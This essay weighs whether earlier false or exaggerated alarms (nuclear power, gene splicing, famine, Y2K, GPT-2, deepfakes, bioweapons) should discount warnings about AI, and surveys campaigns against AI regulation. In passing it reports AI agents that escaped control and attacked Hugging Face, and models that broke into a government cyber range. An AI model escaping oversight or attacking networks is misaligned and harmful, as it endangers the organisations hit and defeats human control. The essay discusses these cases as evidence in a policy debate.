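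Near misses also help in judging these warnings. Four weeks after Snow's speech, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had kept one of them from exploding. In October 1962 the officer Vasily Arkhipov reportedly talked a Soviet submarine captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. In 1983 another Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of five American missiles was false.

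The safeguards worked each time, including the human ones, but a system that depends on its last safeguard is less safe than it appears from its record. If five such incidents each had a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster, the chance of surviving all five would be only 59 percent.

### Does the nuclear record apply to AI?

Nuclear power's history supports Andreessen's important point that excessive caution can kill people whom nobody will be able to name. But the benefit of 100 terawatt-hours of electricity was certain and coal's death rate was known, while the lives that a future AI model might save are still a forecast. It is inconsistent for opponents of regulation to demand proof of harm from safety advocates while treating these benefits as facts.

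The history also partly supports Clark. Germany closed its reactors because of the Fukushima accident in Japan, so a careful AI developer could suffer for a careless rival's disaster. Mild early rules might not prevent such a reaction, since American reactors needed federal licenses long before Three Mile Island. Clark has also warned, in a passage quoted by Willison, that "policy is a ratchet" and governments rarely give powers back. The ALARA radiation standard lasted half a century, which is some evidence for this.

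Other features of nuclear power apply poorly to AI. Engineers can measure the rate of reactor accidents by counting meltdowns and years of operation, but frontier AI has no comparable record. The attack on Hugging Face is one incident, and nobody knows how many similar tests ended without trouble. Mandatory incident reports would help build such a record, much as reports of near misses help nuclear regulators find weak points before a meltdown.

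The damage from a reactor accident also has a limit, set by the radioactive material in the core, the weather and the number of people nearby. A dangerous AI model could run in thousands of places at once, and the worst outcome that advocates fear is human extinction. If a technology's greatest danger is a single event that has never happened, a low average death toll so far would not be reassuring.

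Radiation science is also far more mature than the study of AI risk. Radiation scientists disagree mainly about small doses, and they estimate that risk by extrapolating from the harm measured at large doses. People who forecast an AI catastrophe have to extrapolate from small incidents to a disaster nobody has observed, involving systems whose abilities developers can't reliably predict. Their forecasts could be as inflated as Gofman's or as optimistic as Rasmussen's, and there is no data like that on atomic bomb survivors to check them against.

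AI's variety makes any single comparison doubtful. Clark told the journalist Derek Thompson that AI is like a factory producing cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons at once (Thompson). His colleague Amodei prefers to compare today's AI to cars, airplanes or drugs, which regulators test without trying to stop people from using them. Those industries, like nuclear power, have agreed ways to measure danger. An inspector can check a radiation dose against a limit, but AI has no comparable unit of danger, and the number of operations used in training is a poor substitute.

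## Warnings about gene splicing, famine and the year 2000 computer bug

People who consider AI warnings overblown often cite three predictions besides those about nuclear power: that gene splicing would create new diseases, that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and that computers everywhere would fail on January 1, 2000. None of these disasters happened, but the reasons differ, and only the gene splicing warning was plainly a false alarm.

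### Gene splicing

In 1972 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues joined DNA from a cancer-causing animal virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. They planned to insert the combined DNA into *E. coli*, but Berg dropped the experiment after another scientist, Robert Pollack, raised concerns (Grace, 2015, *The Asilomar Conference*). Biologists soon found an easy way to combine DNA from any two organisms. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked colleagues worldwide to suspend some of these experiments, and everyone apparently did. The following February about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, on the California coast, to decide how to resume them.

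The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) says that the organizers knew too little to estimate the dangers and that many might prove "less serious and/or less probable than we now suspect." They recommended four levels of containment. The lowest required little more than lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench, while the highest required air locks, showers and filtered or incinerated exhaust. For riskier work, biologists were to use bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. They also wanted a few experiments postponed, such as those with toxin genes.

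The National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976, then relaxed them quickly in the early 1980s. By 1995 American laboratories could do most such experiments without special regulation. Berg and Singer (1995), two of the Asilomar organizers, wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists had done millions of experiments without documented harm to public health, and that the colleagues who had seen no risk at all were right. Their concession is credible because they had led the campaign for caution.

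The experiments were probably safe because genes often move between species in nature, which made the work less novel than it seemed, and because altered bacteria usually compete poorly with wild ones. Containment can't explain the safety record, since the weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers believed, according to Grace, and no harm followed when the NIH lifted most of its rules. The warning was therefore a false alarm, at least for ordinary experiments. The record is much weaker evidence about work on the most dangerous pathogens, which laboratories still do under strict containment.

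In a foreword to the memoir of Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, the ethicist LeRoy Walters estimates that the precautions set the field back by two or three years at most. The same methods later produced vaccines and hormones, so even a short delay probably hurt some patients. Fredrickson says the rules also made it harder to find out how large the risks were.

Participants have disagreed about whether the caution was a mistake. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the call for a moratorium but soon turned against it. In a 1977 interview quoted by Distillations, Berg said it had been right at the time but that he didn't know what he would say if he had to do it again. By 2004 he was more positive. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg 2004), he credits the scientists' openness with winning the public's trust and helping them avoid restrictive laws.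 Grace, who wrote her study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that someone who sees a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe may be right to recommend precautions while expecting them to prove unnecessary.

Hurlbut (2025) notes in *Taking responsibility* that people still celebrate Asilomar as a model of scientists governing themselves. It is a poor precedent for voluntary rules, because the NIH could withhold grants. When the researcher Martin Cline tried gene therapy on two patients without authorization in 1980, the agency restricted his funding for three years. Berg doubted that the model would work for disputes involving strong economic interests, which AI companies have and the biologists of 1975 mostly lacked.

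### Paul Ehrlich's famines

The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich was much more certain. In his 1968 bestseller, *The Population Bomb*, he declared that the battle to feed humanity was over and that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death," regardless of any new emergency programs. He expected the world's death rate to rise substantially and wrote that India could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980.

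The death rate fell instead. Famines killed several million people in the 1970s, a few percent of the low end of Ehrlich's forecast, and war and politics caused much of the starvation. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge government was largely responsible. The economist Amartya Sen later showed that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974, when it suffered a famine, than in the years just before and after. Floods had left farm laborers without work while the price of rice rose sharply, so they could not afford the available food. India's population grew by more than 150 million between 1968 and 1980 without mass famine, although many Indians remained malnourished.

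New crop varieties explain much of the difference. Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder working in Mexico, had developed short, sturdy wheat that could carry heavy heads of grain without falling over. India imported 18,000 tons of the seed in 1966, and with more fertilizer and irrigation its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tons in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Researchers in the Philippines developed similar varieties of rice. The economists Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin estimated in 2003 that without modern varieties, food energy per person in developing countries would have been more than 10% lower.

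The wider fear of famine had some basis, and it led to action that helped avert some of the harm. Concern about hunger and population growth had prompted American foundations to pay for this research since the 1940s. Ehrlich's own forecast, however, was wrong. His book doesn't deserve credit for the action either, because India planted the new wheat before he published it, and he had said that no such effort could prevent the disaster.

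Ehrlich and his wife, Anne, wrote in 2009 that the book's worst flaw may have been that it was "much too optimistic about the future." They argued that new farming methods had only delayed the problem, while doing great damage to the environment. Borlaug had also called his success a breathing space. But a forecaster who gets the decade wrong has to offer a new date or some other way to check the claim. Otherwise, no number of good harvests could count against it. The trend has also moved away from Ehrlich's forecast, with the average number of children per woman falling from about five when he wrote to fewer than two and a half now.

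The fear of overpopulation also did great harm. Ehrlich wrote that the United States should have pressed India to sterilize every man with three or more children, and called this "coercion in a good cause." During the state of emergency that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared in 1975, Indian officials sterilized about 8 million people in one year, many under threat of losing jobs, rations or housing. A government inquiry recorded more than 1,700 deaths linked to the operations. In 1983 alone, Chinese officials enforcing the one-child policy carried out about 20 million sterilizations. China's birth rate had fallen by more than half in the 1970s, before that policy began.

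Neither government acted because of one American book. India had its own advocates of population control, and foreign lenders and aid agencies encouraged them. Still, the certainty that hundreds of millions would otherwise starve made forced surgery look merciful. This history is the best argument for people who cite Ehrlich against AI safety advocates. A forecast of catastrophe can justify almost anything to someone who is sure of it. The severity of a measure should therefore depend on how good the evidence is and how easily a government can undo the damage if the forecast fails, and a testing requirement is far easier to reverse than a sterilization.

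### The year 2000 bug

To save memory, early programmers stored years as two digits, so many programs would read "00" as 1900. A bank's computer might calculate a century of interest, or a factory's might flag every machine as overdue for maintenance. In a 1993 *Computerworld* article called "Doomsday 2000," the Canadian consultant Peter de Jager compared what was coming to a car crash. The economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a global recession at 70 percent, and some survivalists expected civilization to collapse.

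Companies and governments searched billions of lines of code for dates. The consulting firm Gartner estimated that this would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide, and the US Commerce Department put the American share at about $100 billion. Both figures are rough, partly because many companies used the deadline as a reason to replace old computers they would have replaced soon anyway.

Little went wrong when the year 2000 began. The Pentagon could not use data from some spy satellites for several hours, and radiation-monitoring equipment failed at a Japanese nuclear plant without endangering anyone. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and 154 of them received wrong results from a test for the risk of Down syndrome. Two had abortions as a result, and four who were wrongly classed as low risk gave birth to children with the condition.

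The year 2000 bug was real, because unrepaired systems failed before 2000. In the mid-1990s the cash registers at a Michigan grocery repeatedly crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. When Chrysler set the clocks forward at one of its plants in a 1997 test, the security system shut down and no one could leave. Programmers found and fixed many such faults, which averted some harm.

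It is harder to say how much trouble the year 2000 repairs prevented, because countries that started late or spent little also had few problems. Italy did little until 1999. The US State Department was worried enough about Russia and Ukraine to let embassy staff leave, but both countries got through the new year without serious trouble. In a 2005 article, the economist John Quiggin argued that much of the work was unnecessary, citing the experience of such countries and of small businesses and schools that had done almost nothing. He thought organizations should have repaired their critical systems in advance and fixed the rest only if they failed.

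Defenders of the effort answer that Russia and Italy relied less on old custom-built software than American banks did. Late starters could also use repairs already developed for customers elsewhere, so other countries' spending partly protected unprepared ones. Both points are sound, but they don't explain why American schools and small firms that did little also escaped. Most likely, repairs to banks, telephone networks and power companies prevented serious disruption, and much of the remaining money was wasted. The forecasts of social collapse were probably false alarms, since people can usually work around a failed computer for a few days.

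### Telling a false alarm from an averted harm

When a predicted disaster does not happen, researchers can examine what happened after a government lifted the precautions, as the NIH did with gene splicing, or compare places that took very different precautions, as with the year 2000 bug. They can also look for small early failures of the predicted kind, such as those of the grocery's cash registers.

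Failing to separate false alarms from disasters that precautions prevented badly distorts the record. Suppose experts issue 100 warnings, of which 40 are about real dangers and 60 are false alarms. Each real danger will do $5 billion of damage unless it is prevented. Governments act on every warning, at a cost of $1 billion each, and prevent 30 of the 40 disasters. A critic who counts every warning not followed by a disaster as a false alarm will report that 90 percent were false and that the $100 billion was wasted. In fact 60 percent were false, and the precautions prevented $150 billion of damage. If governments had prevented 39 of the disasters, the critic's figure would have risen to 99 percent, so more effective precautions would have made the experts look worse. An advocate who credits precautions with preventing a disaster in all 90 cases makes the opposite mistake and puts the damage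 prevented at $450 billion.

Some warnings identify a real danger but misjudge when it will arrive. In early 1976 a new influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the program because of a rare paralyzing illness among recipients. By mid-December they knew of 107 cases, six of them fatal. The virus never returned. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, write that one government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared. Officials rejected the idea because distribution would take too long.

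The experts were wrong about that winter but right that a virus from pigs could cause another pandemic. A different pig virus caused one in 2009, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that it killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year. When a danger is real but its timing is uncertain, the best precautions are those that remain useful however long the danger takes to arrive, such as vaccine factories and disease surveillance, whereas a mass vaccination campaign is useful only if the timing is right.

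### How common are false alarms?

The best-known attempt to count regulatory false positives is *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner. They searched books, articles and websites and interviewed experts to find cases that somebody had called needless regulation. Most of the 88 cases they found came from a few critics of environmental rules. A case counted as a genuine false positive only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence," meaning 67 to 95 percent, that the risk did not exist. To judge the evidence, they relied first on international scientific panels, then on national ones, and on individual studies where neither had reviewed the question.

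Hansen and Tickner updated the review in 2013 for the European Environment Agency, an EU body, and listed every case.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Loss of the ozone layer |
| Scientists had not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| People raised an alarm, but regulators did not act | 11 | Measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
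| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk would have created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three genuine false positives were the 1976 vaccinations, the slow approval of irradiated food in the United States, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives is misplaced.

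The risk analyst Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to measure the problem but thought the criteria biased the result. He said, for example, that the researchers treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as facts and statistical associations as proven causes. He concluded that such criteria could classify a nonexistent risk as real.

Some of the table's verdicts look doubtful. It lists monosodium glutamate, a common flavoring, as a real risk, although the US Food and Drug Administration considers it safe. But the errors don't all favor regulation, since the table also lists the human form of mad cow disease as unsettled, even though it has killed 178 people in Britain.

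The definition of a false positive matters more than the verdict on any single case. A critique by the Scientific Alliance, published by Cambridge Network, objects that Hansen and Tickner count an alarm as a false positive only if regulators acted on it. They therefore left out the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. That was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, since large studies found no link, and it did harm by persuading many British parents not to vaccinate their children. Hansen and Tickner wanted to know how often precaution leads to bad regulation, which is a reasonable question but a narrower one than whether people should believe warnings.

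The 4 genuine cases are about 5 percent of the 88, but broader definitions give a much higher share. Adding all 11 unregulated alarms would raise it to 17 percent, although a few of these were about real dangers, such as the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. If every unsettled case also turned out to be false, the share would be 53 percent.

The review covers only warnings that critics had already called false positives, so its percentages measure how often that accusation held up by the review's standards, not how likely a new warning is to be false. The list excludes warnings that everyone accepts, such as those about cholera in drinking water, and false alarms that nobody wrote about. The 88 cases also omit at least one good candidate, gene splicing, which the NIH regulated and for which later evidence revealed no special danger.

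The agency's case studies have the opposite bias. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), like its 2001 predecessor, consists mainly of cases in which people ignored warnings that proved correct. Hansen and Tickner write that the editors of the 2001 volume asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received no suitable ones. That is weak evidence that such examples are rare, since Hansen and his colleagues later found four. The Scientific Alliance calls the 2013 volume highly political and argues that even justified rules can go too far, for example by requiring householders to treat ceiling boards with traces of asbestos as hazardous waste. The environmentalist Meynen, in a 2013 piece also titled *Late lessons from early warnings*, recommends the report but criticizes it for studying each hazard in a separate chapter.

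Nobody seriously disputes the agency's strongest cases. In 1898 a British factory inspector reported that asbestos dust was harmful, but Britain did not ban the last kinds of asbestos until 1999. The World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year to asbestos exposure at work. Public health experts warned against leaded gasoline in the 1920s, after the lead additive had poisoned workers who made it, but drivers in at least one country could still buy the fuel until 2021.

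Governments acted in time to protect the ozone layer. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would destroy the ozone that blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. In 1987, after British scientists had found a hole in the layer over Antarctica, governments agreed to phase the gases out. NASA researchers later calculated that without such limits two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. Hansen and Tickner found that critics had called the danger exaggerated in 1994, well before the layer began to recover.

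Any list of famous warnings is a biased sample, because people remember the ones that make a good story. They remember Ehrlich's forecast because it was so confident and so wrong, and the asbestos warnings because so many people died. They soon forget a warning that led to a cheap, effective repair, which probably makes both warnings and precautions look worse than they are. They also forget false alarms that caused no fuss, which has the opposite effect. To estimate how often warnings prove right, someone would have to record them as experts make them, with a date and a stated probability for each, and then check all of them years later.

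## Earlier warnings about AI itself

Most well-known warnings about AI came without a date or a probability, so people can argue indefinitely about whether they came true. Critics who say that AI safety advocates have been wrong before usually cite OpenAI's decision to hold back a text generator in 2019, the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, or fears that deepfakes would decide the 2024 elections or that open-weight models would soon help people make biological weapons. The election warning was the most clearly wrong, but it did not come mainly from safety advocates.

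### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write a page of reasonable text about a familiar subject roughly half the time. OpenAI released only a much smaller version. Its *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists possible misuses of such systems, including misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the limited release an experiment, wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today," and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model.

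The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, although people have attributed it to OpenAI ever since. *Scientists have made an AI that they think is too dangerous to release* (Robitzski, 2019) was a typical headline. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called a similar headline overwrought, and IEEE Spectrum described the media reaction as overblown. The phrase exaggerates OpenAI's position, though not grossly. OpenAI did withhold the model over "concerns about malicious applications," and its staff may have put things more strongly to reporters, but the decision was a tentative response to possible misuse rather than a confident forecast of harm.

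OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November, using the intervals to study the risks. In one experiment, 72 percent of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. Another research group showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But by November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" and had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model.

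Nobody documented a wave of GPT-2 forgeries before or after the full release, so holding the model back cannot explain the absence of harm. The warning was wrong about GPT-2 but more accurate about later models, which people have used for every purpose OpenAI listed.

In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark helped write the 2019 announcement before they co-founded Anthropic. He accuses them of repeating a "scare, hype, release" routine for seven years. His latest example is Mythos, which Anthropic released with safeguards two months after calling it too dangerous for the public. Marcus notes that the company's valuation rose during those two months.

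A developer that delays a model to add safeguards intends to release it eventually, so the release doesn't show that the danger was invented, even though such warnings are good publicity. Anthropic also had much better evidence than OpenAI did in 2019. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, its previous model produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181 working attacks, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, had independently noticed that AI-written reports of security flaws had suddenly changed from mostly worthless to serious.

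### The pause letter

The March 2023 letter said that AI laboratories were in an out-of-control race, and it asked whether society should risk losing control of its civilization. It gave no date for a disaster and did not say that the next model would cause one, so the harmless release of GPT-5 does not prove the signatories wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought the letter asked for too little, wrote in *Time* that week that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under current conditions, the most likely result was that everyone would die. Nobody has built such a system yet, so his prediction is untested.

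A recommendation can be bad even if no prediction behind it failed. In the three years after the proposed 2023 pause, developers trained many models more powerful than GPT-4 without a catastrophe, so the pause would not have prevented one in that period. Its supporters can answer that the time would have gone into safety methods that the world needs now. Amodei doubts that the models of 2023 were advanced enough for that work. In hindsight, the case for that pause looks weak, so it is fair to ask for more evidence when the same people call another pause urgent.

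### Deepfakes and the 2024 elections

Sam Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that he was nervous about AI-generated disinformation in the following year's election. In January 2024, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked false information, including the AI-generated kind, as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Election officials, journalists and disinformation researchers spread this warning more than people worried about superintelligence did, though the pause letter had also mentioned propaganda.

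Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Biden won anyway, and the Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant responsible $6 million. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. Meta had an interest in a low figure, but Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing 78 political deepfakes collected by *Wired*. Half were not meant to deceive anyone, and people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

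Precautions may have helped a little. American regulators banned AI voices in unsolicited calls, and 20 technology companies promised to look for deceptive election content. But no deepfake clearly changed an election result in countries with far weaker protections either. The prediction that deepfakes would decide the 2024 elections was very probably wrong. Many people, including Altman, said only that deepfakes might do harm, and a few deepfakes did.

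### Biological weapons

In July 2023 Amodei told the Senate that within two to three years AI systems might supply the missing knowledge for large-scale biological attacks, unless developers added safeguards. That autumn, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned, without giving a date, that publishing the weights of future models would spread the ability to obtain pandemic viruses.

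The first controlled studies did not support immediate alarm. In a 2024 experiment by the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, teams planning a mock attack did no better with a language model than with the internet alone. Later evidence is mixed. In December 2025, the British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. But the research group Active Site had run a randomized trial with 153 novices in mid-2025 and found less benefit. Those with AI were no more likely than those without it to complete a whole sequence of laboratory tasks, although they did somewhat better on most individual steps.

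Nobody is known to have carried out a biological attack with the help of an open-weight model. This is weak evidence that the warning was wrong, because very few people attempt such attacks by any means, and the warning was about what models would make possible. The period covered by Amodei's warning ended in July 2026, but its accuracy is hard to judge because it assumed a lack of safeguards, and the leading developers did add them. The MIT warning has no deadline. Advocates who said in 2023 that that year's open-weight models already gave terrorists a decisive advantage were wrong, but the claim that later models might do so remains unresolved.

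### Forecasts that were too cautious

People who say that AI is overhyped have recently predicted AI's abilities less accurately than the people they criticize. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and advances they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen.

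| Forecast | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long people take | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
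| Superforecasters: combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers: solving an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so he has some stake in the conclusion, but he includes his own errors. One was to expect test scores to rise by the same number of points each time. When progress had doubled a score from 2 to 4 percent, he expected similar progress to raise a score of 10 percent to about 12, but it can double that score to 20.

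Safety researchers' forecasts have also been too cautious. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published an influential forecast for AI with general human abilities, centered on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says this date no longer seems plausible, and Cotra had moved it to 2040 by 2022.

The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, made a similar mistake over a much shorter period. Its staff spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without deliberately planting a way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, the institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) that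 the two models had succeeded in all 23 of their completed runs. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168. In April, the best model had finished a much easier test in only 3 of 10 attempts.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of the cybersecurity tasks a model could handle was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months (Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). Task length would grow about 2.8 times in a year at the first rate and about 5.9 times at the second. Newer models then improved faster than even the second estimate implied.

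Some forecasts predicted faster progress than has occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems automate their own development and become superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated that real progress was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to 75 percent. At the revised rate, an event that the scenario placed two years away would take two years and eight months. The scenario's main predictions are not yet due.

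The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists four clear misses, including Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete and Amodei's claim that it would write 90 percent of code by late 2025. The site had settled only five forecasts, all chosen because they were high-profile, so its 20 percent success rate means very little. But Hinton was wrong about a forecast he had called "completely obvious," since hospitals still employ radiologists.

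### Are the risks speculative?

All these results concern models' abilities or revenue. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, expected AI to have little effect on employment or total economic output by now, and they were right. The best current skeptical argument starts from the fact that a model can pass a test long before it changes how people live.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly. They argue that the speed at which people and organizations change will limit AI's effects more than its abilities will. In medicine, for example, AI might find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on open-ended work and on tasks with answers a computer can check, where it has improved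 rapidly. When they had AI agents attempt original AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. If AI cannot do such research, forecasts in which it rapidly improves itself are premature.

Narayanan and Kapoor had set out the underlying view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call a catastrophic loss of control speculative because it is unknown whether the danger exists at all. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but a 10 percent chance of an AI takeover mostly reflects that ignorance. They would rather governments reduce the ignorance and invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, because resilience is useful whichever theory of AI is right.

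This is a good objection to precise-sounding probabilities of extinction, but a much weaker one to warnings about cyberattacks, because testers can measure a model's hacking abilities directly. The Zero Energy result is limited because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more internal access than planned. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He also said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

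The main reply to Kapoor and colleagues is that the bottlenecks they describe mostly slow people who follow rules. A hospital must train its staff and satisfy regulators before it uses a new system, but a criminal needs no approval and may need to succeed only once. An AI system that escapes control, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, does not have to wait for customers either. The institutional slowness that delays AI's benefits can also help attackers. Haigh advised organizations to fix security flaws within hours, but many now take weeks or months.

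Attackers face bottlenecks too. Hackers must get into a network, avoid its defenders and find a way to profit, while a would-be bioterrorist needs materials and practical skill. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. The balance between these forces is an open question, and Kapoor and colleagues are right that a benchmark score does not measure it.

They want more measurement and early warning of AI's effects, so their position gives little support to opponents of testing and disclosure. They also acknowledge that slowing change can provide valuable time. They disagree with safety advocates mainly about priorities, because they think that both the AI companies and the companies' fiercest critics focus on the models and neglect everything around the models.

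### How much should a failed warning count?

When a predicted disaster does not happen, how much trust the forecaster should lose depends on how confident the warning was. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be careful or alarmist. Disasters that a careful forecaster gives a 10 percent chance happen 10 percent of the time, while those that an alarmist gives the same chance happen 1 percent of the time. After one such warning with no disaster, the listener's confidence that the forecaster is careful should fall only from 50 to about 48 percent, because even a careful forecaster would usually see nothing happen. After ten such warnings about unrelated dangers, all without a disaster, it should fall to about 28 percent.

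Now suppose the forecaster had said 90 percent, and that disasters follow 90 percent of such warnings from careful forecasters and 10 percent of those from alarmists. A single failed warning should cut the listener's confidence that the forecaster is careful from 50 to 10 percent. By this standard, Hinton's failed radiology forecast should considerably reduce listeners' trust in him on how quickly AI will replace professionals, while OpenAI's hesitant statement about GPT-2 should reduce their trust in OpenAI very little. Listeners should also have less trust in a skeptical researcher who was sure in 2024 that AI would not solve a famous mathematical problem for decades.

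A failed warning about one AI system is poor evidence about a different one, even if the warning was badly wrong. GPT-2 did little harm partly because it was not very good. OpenAI noted at the time that it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. That weakness has no bearing on a 2026 model that can break into a well-protected network. Testing the newer model is a better way to learn what it can do than consulting its critics' record from 2019.

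A forecaster's record matters more when a claim can't be tested, such as the claim that a future superintelligence would escape human control. Advocates have neither discredited themselves nor earned much trust on that question, because their most serious predictions are about a time that hasn't arrived, and often give no date. They could build a record by making more predictions about the near future. For example, the AI Security Institute says that open-weight models may match the Astra models' cyber abilities in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. If the institute gave a probability, people could learn something about its judgment whether or not this happened.

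## How the campaigns compare with each other and with tobacco and oil

Opponents of AI safety rules have used arguments besides the history of false alarms. Their campaigns had different targets, but several arguments and methods recur.

| Target | Main opponents | Leading argument | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, OpenAI, Google, Meta | It would hurt start-ups and open-weight models | Public letters, lobbying | Vetoed; a milder law followed in 2025 |
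| EU AI Act, 2022–2026 | American developers, Mistral, Aleph Alpha, three governments | Europe would fall behind | Meetings with officials, position papers | Frontier duties in force; high-risk rules postponed |
| State AI laws, 2025–2026 | Trump administration, OpenAI, Google, trade groups | A patchwork of laws would help China | Federal bills, an executive order, lawsuits | No federal preemption; a Utah bill died and Colorado replaced its law |
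| Candidates who favor regulation, 2026 | Leading the Future | The country needs one light standard | Advertisements, mostly on other subjects | Alex Bores lost; the new Congress is less friendly to preemption |
| Safety groups, 2025–2026 | OpenAI, a vendor for Leading the Future | Rivals or rich donors are behind them | Subpoenas, an automated news site | Some groups lost time and money but kept campaigning |
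| Slowdown calls, September 2026 | President Trump, David Sacks, Jensen Huang | The danger is a hoax or a bid for regulatory capture | Posts, interviews, private advice | A voluntary pledge; no binding limit |

The opponents usually lost public votes in legislatures, such as those on SB 1047 in California and the moratorium in the US Senate. They did better when one official could decide or few outsiders were watching, as with Newsom's veto, the White House letter to Utah and the drafting of the EU's code of practice. The delay to the EU's high-risk rules is an exception, because a large majority of the European Parliament supported it.

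### Objections to each bill

Many opponents said they supported regulation but opposed the particular bill being considered. Sam Altman recommended licensing to Congress, but OpenAI later opposed a California bill that required no license. This alone is weak evidence of insincerity, since someone can want a law and honestly dislike every draft so far. Opponents' response to a bill without the flaw they complained about is better evidence of whether they were sincere.

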